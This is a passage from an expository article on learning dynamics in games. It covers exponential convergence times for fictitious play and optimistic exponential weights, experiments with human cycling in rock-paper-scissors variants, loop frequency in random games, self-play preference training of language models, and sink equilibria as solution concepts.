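| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cells with payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on form an inward spiral. At each step, one player changes action and both players' payoffs rise by 1. The only equilibrium is the cell with payoff 11. If the players start at the cell with payoff 1, in the bottom left corner, they have to go through every cell of the spiral.

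Each phase of play stays in one cell. In the cell that pays p, the next action gains only 1 per round on the action in use, which would already have earned p − 1 per round throughout the previous two phases. If L(p) is the length of the phase, the next action therefore needs

L(p) = (p − 1) × [L(p − 1) + L(p − 2)]

rounds to catch up. Starting from one round in the first cell, the phases last 1, 1, 4, 15, 76, 455, 3,186, 25,487, 229,384 and 2,293,839 rounds. The multiplier p − 1 keeps growing, so the phases lengthen faster than any exponential with a fixed base.

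| Actions per player | Rounds before the players first reach the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 4 | 552 |
| 6 | about 2.6 million |
| 8 | about 59 billion |

These figures assume that players break every tie in favor of the next action on the spiral. Convergence takes longer under any other rule. With n actions per player, a random starting pair is the outer corner with probability 1/n², so the average time over random starts is still more than exponential. Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not help, because it must also put most of its weight on the best cell.

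Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, adapt the spiral to exponential weights and most other regularised-leader rules. These rules mix actions, which makes it harder to keep play on the spiral, but they can still need exponentially many rounds, even with shrinking step sizes. By contrast, gradient play that does not accumulate scores at the edge can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that fictitious play with n players, each with two actions, can take a number of rounds doubly exponential in n, although there are only 2ⁿ combinations of actions.

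### How optimistic exponential weights stalls

Old scores cause the same difficulty for optimistic exponential weights, even though its current strategies converge in zero-sum games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-action game in which this convergence can take arbitrarily long. The row player pays the column player the amount in the table, where δ is a small positive number.

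| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The row player chooses row 1 with probability x, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability y. At equilibrium x = 1/(1 + δ) and y = 1/(2 + 2δ), or about 0.990 and 0.495 for δ = 0.01. The column player earns (1 + δ)x − 1 more from column 1 than from column 2. This difference ranges from −1 to δ, so y can fall quickly but rises only slowly.

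Play starts with both probabilities at ½ and goes through three stages:

- Column 1 is clearly worse, so y falls. Row 1 then becomes cheaper for the row player, and x rises past its equilibrium value.
- Column 1 is now slightly better, and y climbs back to equilibrium over about 1/δ rounds. Row 1 stays cheaper the whole time and builds up a lead of order 1/δ in the row player's scores.
- Once y passes its equilibrium value, row 2 is cheaper, but the row player needs on the order of 1/δ further rounds to wear down the lead of row 1. Meanwhile, y continues to rise.

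At the end of the climb in the second stage, the gap is only about δ/2. During the third stage it grows to a size that does not depend on δ. Play then repeats the loop on a smaller scale and eventually converges. In the simulation with δ = 0.01, x came so close to 1 that Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits.

Halving δ roughly doubles the length of the stall. So for any number of rounds, some two-action game with payoffs between 0 and 1 still has a gap above the same constant after that many rounds. This rules out any guarantee for the current strategies that depends only on the number of actions and rounds.

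Optimistic gradient play has such a guarantee, of order 1/√t, if each strategy stops at the edge. A row player at x = 1 then turns back as soon as row 2 has the lower loss. If the scores keep growing at the edge, optimistic gradient play stalls like the exponential version. Grand-Clément, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the convergence of learning dynamics in games*, also simulated pairs in which only one player kept its full record of scores, and found that this alone could cause the stall.

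Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the stall using the energy of the players' scores. Optimistic exponential weights lowers this energy at every step, but only slightly near the boundary, where the energy surface is almost flat. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to halve the divergence from equilibrium grows exponentially in one divided by the smallest equilibrium probability. They prove matching upper and lower bounds, so a better analysis cannot remove this dependence.

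Convergence can also be measured by how close the players come to equilibrium in their best round so far, even if they later move away. In two-action games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the smallest gap up to round T falls at a rate of about 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the payoffs. No payoff-independent rate exists for the distance between the strategies and the equilibrium. The players may soon reach strategies from which neither could gain much by deviating, yet remain far from the equilibrium probabilities for arbitrarily long.

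### Averages that never settle on one equilibrium

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the averages approach the set of equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games the averages never converge to a single equilibrium, no matter how the players break ties.

In Moon's simplest example, the matcher and the mismatcher each choose 1 or 2, and the mismatcher loses 1 if they match. The mismatcher can instead pass and lose ¼ whatever the matcher does. At equilibrium the mismatcher always passes. The matcher may play 1 with any probability from ¼ to ¾, because the mismatcher's expected loss is then at least ¼ with either number.

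Suppose the matcher is playing 1 and has done so in half the rounds so far. The mismatcher passes, which gives the matcher the same payoff from either number, so the difference between the matcher's scores does not change. The matcher keeps playing 1 until the frequency of 1 exceeds ¾. The mismatcher now does better with 2 and plays it for a few rounds, just long enough to make 2 the matcher's best reply. The matcher then plays 2 until the frequency of 1 has fallen to ¼, and the pattern repeats with 1 and 2 swapped.

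The record must triple in length for the frequency to fall from ¾ to ¼ without any new 1s. Each sweep therefore lasts about three times as long as the one before, and the matcher's average moves between ¼ and ¾ forever. The mismatcher deviates less and less often from passing, so the duality gap still goes to zero.

Moon proves that the same failure occurs whenever one player's equilibrium strategies are all fully mixed and fill a region of positive size, and that player's record starts outside the region. A player with no record meets the last condition. Inside the region, the opponent's equilibrium action leaves the score differences unchanged, so the player keeps moving in the same direction. At the edge, the opponent's deviations favour some of the player's actions over others, and the player cannot keep using all of them as often as a fixed mixed strategy would require. If the payoffs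 are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is almost always unique, so the problem does not arise, but it can when payoffs take only a few values, such as whole numbers.

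## Do people and trained programs cycle, and what should then be predicted?

The players so far have followed fixed rules exactly, but people forget, experiment and try to outguess each other, so only laboratory studies can show whether they cycle. An experimenter sees the actions people take but not the probabilities behind them. One sign of cycling is that a player tends to choose the best reply to the opponent's last move, which a player mixing at random would ignore.

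### Pairs of students over a hundred rounds

In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006), 128 students in Montreal played one of two three-action games in fixed pairs for 100 rounds. In both games the best replies form a cycle and the only equilibrium is fully mixed. One game becomes zero-sum if its payoffs are rescaled, so learning should converge to the equilibrium. The other is a relative of Shapley's game. A tie earns nothing, the loser gets 108 points and the winner gets between 324 and 432. Its equilibrium should be unstable if the stakes are high enough to outweigh the noise in people's choices, so some pairs played each game for higher stakes. The students saw the full history of play but not their opponent's payoffs, which made collusion harder.

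In both games the average frequencies settled after about 25 rounds and stayed near the equilibrium. For the unstable game they were as follows.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Low stakes | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| High stakes | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

These averages show no sign of the ever-longer phases that ordinary fictitious play would produce. But the students did not mix independently either, since in most comparisons they chose the best reply to the opponent's last action significantly more often than they chose that action overall. This pattern appeared in both games and, over the full 100 rounds, was no stronger in the unstable one. The only difference in the expected direction was that, from the first 50 rounds to the last 50, the two players' actions became more closely linked in the unstable game and less closely linked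 in the stable one. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins conclude that noisy fictitious play with a fairly short memory fits the behaviour better than the classical version.

### A rival prediction for the average

In an unstable game, if players give recent rounds more weight than old ones, the laps of the Shapley polygon stop lengthening and long-run average play converges to the average position over one lap. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins called this point the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP.

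The polygon average is easy to calculate for the best-response dynamics, in which the strategy x moves towards the current best reply b according to x′ = b − x. After a full lap x is back where it started, so x′ averages zero and the average of x equals the average of b. Each action's weight in the polygon average is therefore the share of the lap during which it is the best reply. If rock, paper and scissors all have the same stakes, each is the best reply for a third of the lap, and the prediction coincides with the Nash equilibrium. An experiment therefore needs unequal stakes to distinguish the two predictions.

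Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) designed two games for this purpose in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. The table gives a player's payoff in each game against an opponent who plays A, B or C.

| Own action | Unstable game: A, B, C | Stable game: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 |
| B | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 |
| C | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 |

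Both games have the same equilibrium, with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ and a payoff of 48. Compared with a tie, a win in the unstable game adds 12, 12 or 6 and a loss subtracts 60, 60 or 30. In the stable game, a win adds 60, 60 or 30 and a loss subtracts 12, 12 or 6, so by Zeeman's condition its equilibrium attracts play in a population.

In the unstable game, a lap of the polygon takes 4.82 units of time. A is the best reply for 1.16 of them, B for 1.49 and C for 2.17. This gives a polygon average of 0.24 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.45 for C, and an average payoff of 51.1. A third game reverses the roles of A and B in the unstable game, so the cycle should run the other way and the predictions for A and B should swap.

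### Groups of eight in continuous time

The experiment had 11 sessions with eight students each, from Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student played against the average strategy of the group. They chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what each point would currently earn. Each period lasted three minutes, and the students' strategies moved in one of four ways:

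- slow: the strategy travelled towards the latest click and needed ten seconds to get from one corner to another
- instant: the strategy jumped to the click
- discrete with mixtures: everyone moved together every nine seconds
- discrete with single actions: the same, but only the corners were available

Under slow adjustment, the group circled the equilibrium in the predicted direction about ten times in a typical period of the unstable game. The direction reversed in the game with A and B swapped. Instant adjustment produced faster and more jagged cycles. To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle. Even in the stable game, a group with instant adjustment crossed this line 24.1 times per period in the predicted direction and 5.8 times in the other. In discrete time, the paths did not look clearly cyclic. The unstable game still had significant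 cycles, but the stable game did not.

Cason and colleagues review two earlier discrete-time experiments, one of them their own, that reported no cycles. One of the two had 30 sessions of eight people, in games with a loss of 1 and a win of 0.1, 1 or 3. Play was further from equilibrium than chance would explain only with the smallest win, where theory predicts instability.

The theory predicted the size of the cycles less well. In the stable game they should have died out, but groups with continuous adjustment were still about 0.1 away from equilibrium in later periods. The unstable game produced larger cycles under all four kinds of adjustment, but they stayed well inside the Shapley polygon. Imprecise best replies would explain this, since noise pulls play towards the middle. In the stable game, large enough steps can sustain a cycle that would otherwise shrink.

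The next table compares average play in the unstable game with the two predictions. The distances are straight-line distances between sets of frequencies.

| Adjustment | A, B, C | Distance from equilibrium | Distance from polygon average | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.228, 0.281, 0.491 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 49.08 |
| Instant | 0.247, 0.318, 0.435 | 0.094 | 0.017 | 49.82 |
| Discrete, mixtures | 0.225, 0.342, 0.433 | 0.117 | 0.040 | 49.70 |
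| Discrete, single actions | 0.205, 0.337, 0.458 | 0.107 | 0.047 | 50.71 |
| Slow, A and B swapped | 0.303, 0.240, 0.457 | 0.069 | 0.011 | 48.81 |

The polygon average was closer than the equilibrium to the observed frequencies in four of the five cases. The exception was slow adjustment with the original labels, even though slow adjustment produced the clearest cycles. Cason and colleagues could statistically reject the equilibrium frequencies in all five cases and the polygon's in only two.

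The stable game weakens this evidence somewhat. It has no polygon, yet with single actions in discrete time the groups averaged 0.247, 0.320 and 0.433, almost exactly the polygon average of the unstable game. Something else may therefore also draw people towards B. A preference for that button cannot be the explanation, since groups favoured A over B when the two swapped roles. Payoffs differ more clearly between the games. They were above 48 in every version of the unstable game and between 47.57 and 48.03 in the stable one. This is consistent with groups drifting together, because a tie pays 60 in the unstable game and only 36 in the stable one.

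### How common are games that cycle?

Experimenters choose their games because theory predicts something interesting about them. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) instead drew payoffs at random and counted how often best replies form a loop. They started with the simplest learning rule, in which two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. Play then ends either at a pure equilibrium or in a loop.

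A game's loop share is the total size of its loops divided by the sum of that size and the number of its pure equilibria. A loop's size is the number of actions each player uses in it, so a game with one pure equilibrium and one loop of two actions per player has a loop share of 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. The loop share is a rough estimate of how often the simple rule fails to settle.

Loops become more common as the number of actions grows. By the counting formula, only one in eight random two-action games is of the matching-pennies kind. With 30 actions per player, 84% of games contain at least one loop, 36% have no pure equilibrium, and the average loop share is 70%. Loops are also more common when the players' interests conflict. When their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games with ten actions have no loop.

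Pangallo and colleagues then tested whether the loop share predicts the behaviour of more realistic learners. They simulated six algorithms on 1,000 random games with 20 actions, with 100 starting points per game. The algorithms were reinforcement learning, fictitious play, the replicator dynamics, and three versions of experience-weighted attraction (one deterministic, one random, and one whose players anticipate the opponent's next update). For every algorithm, the weighted R² between the loop share and the observed rate of non-convergence was above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. When they replaced the payoffs with 1 for a best reply and 0 for anything else, the relation became almost perfect for every algorithm except fictitious play, which often converges to mixed equilibria that the simple rule cannot reach.

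These figures are averages over games with the same loops and pure equilibria, so any one game may behave differently. Players who fail to converge usually play chaotically rather than following the loop closely. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that a loop is a sign of a more complicated payoff structure that makes convergence difficult.

Real conflicts may not resemble random games. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work on random ecosystems. Large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, but many real ecosystems have lasted a long time. Markets, auctions and elections may likewise have features that prevent loops, and if so, it would be useful to identify them.

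### Language models trained against themselves

Some methods for training language models on preferences set up a game of this kind. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and each earns the probability that a judge prefers its answer. The game is constant-sum and symmetric. It resembles rock-paper-scissors if the judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Many of the methods approximate mirror descent, a family of rules that includes exponential weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, say that the latest version of the model therefore tends to oscillate around the equilibrium, and that using the average instead would mean storing and running many past versions. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, show that in a game with three possible answers, mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium and three existing training methods cycled.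 Both papers propose a pull towards a reference strategy that changes during training, one of the remedies described earlier. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, instead use optimistic exponential weights. They prove that its current strategy converges at a geometric rate after an initial period, provided that some equilibrium uses every answer.

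None of this work shows a language model cycling. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 rounds and measured win rates. The best version from their method won between 51% and 75% of comparisons with the best versions from six alternatives. One method without the pull improved quickly, then fell behind while its answers grew much longer, which suggests instability but not necessarily a cycle. Wang and colleagues base their claim of oscillation on theory and on Kuhn poker, a small card game, while their language models mostly improved over three or four rounds. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studied a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, whose theoretical guarantee covers only the average of all versions. Over three rounds, win rates against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for one model and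 from 6.8% to 18.4% for another. These were single runs from 2024, and GPT-4o was also the teacher and judge. Three rounds may be less than one full cycle, and win rates against a fixed opponent are a poor way to detect cycles. A direct test would check whether later versions begin to lose to earlier ones.

### What is the solution of a game?

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras argued in 2019 that when learners do not reach the equilibrium, the fault lies with the equilibrium concept rather than the learning rule, and that the solution of a game should be whatever learning leads to in the long run. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, restate this idea as a function that maps a probability distribution over starting strategies to a distribution over the attractors of the learning rule. They use the replicator dynamics as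 the learning rule.

This solution is useful only if we can find the attractors, and the preference graph from the section on repulsion may offer a shortcut. A sink equilibrium is a set of action combinations where following the graph's arrows can lead from any combination to any other, but never out of the set. A pure equilibrium is the simplest case, and Shapley's six-step cycle is another. Unlike Nash equilibria, sink equilibria are easy to compute, taking almost linear time.

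Every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium. Researchers had hoped that each would contain exactly one, but Biggar and Papadimitriou construct a two-player game with two sink equilibria and only one attractor. Players who mix can move through the interior of the strategy space along routes that do not appear in a graph of single switches. In several classes of games, including zero-sum games, each attractor does contain exactly one sink equilibrium.

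Payoffs are another reason to study the cycle, since the equilibrium can underestimate them. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, describes a game with three players in a ring, where each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and that of the player before them. A player earns nothing for matching, 1 for heads against tails and M for tails against heads. With M = 9, everyone plays heads with probability 0.1 at the only equilibrium, and the three together earn 2.7. Under the replicator dynamics, if M is at least 7 and the players start with mixed strategies that are not all the same, play approaches a cycle of six combinations in which two players agree and the third differs. The total payoff then approaches M + 1, which for M = 9 is nearly four times the equilibrium total.

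The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Shapley's game, where the pair earns 3 per round on the cycle and 2 at the equilibrium. In zero-sum games the pair's total cannot change.

Equilibrium strategies have advantages, especially in zero-sum games, where they protect a player against every opponent, including one who does not learn by the expected rule. Liu and colleagues point out that in the language-model game, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. A strategy from a point on a cycle offers no such protection. This is a reason to play the equilibrium, but it does not show that learners will.

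The mixed equilibrium can also be a more precise prediction than a sink equilibrium or an attractor. In matching pennies, the only sink equilibrium contains all four pairs of actions, and the only attractor of the replicator dynamics is the entire square of strategies, so neither rules anything out on its own. The mixed equilibrium correctly gives the long-run average of each player's strategy and payoff.

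A more serious objection to solving games by their learning dynamics is that the answer depends on the learning rule. In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics circle the centre, simultaneous exponential weights spirals away from it, and the extragradient method converges to it. In the random games of Pangallo and colleagues, convergence under different algorithms coincided only about 60% of the time.

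The dependence on the learning rule is weaker in games like Shapley's than in zero-sum games. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that the link between attractors and sink equilibria rests on only two properties of the replicator dynamics, both shared by many other rules: they preserve volume, and actions with zero probability do not affect play among the rest. The 2026 stability test also gives the same stable cycles for the replicator and best-response dynamics.

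The learning rule people follow has to be measured. Cason and colleagues observed cycles of modest size in the unstable game. This is evidence against exact best replies, and stronger evidence against the replicator dynamics, which predict cycles that grow until they reach the edges of the triangle.
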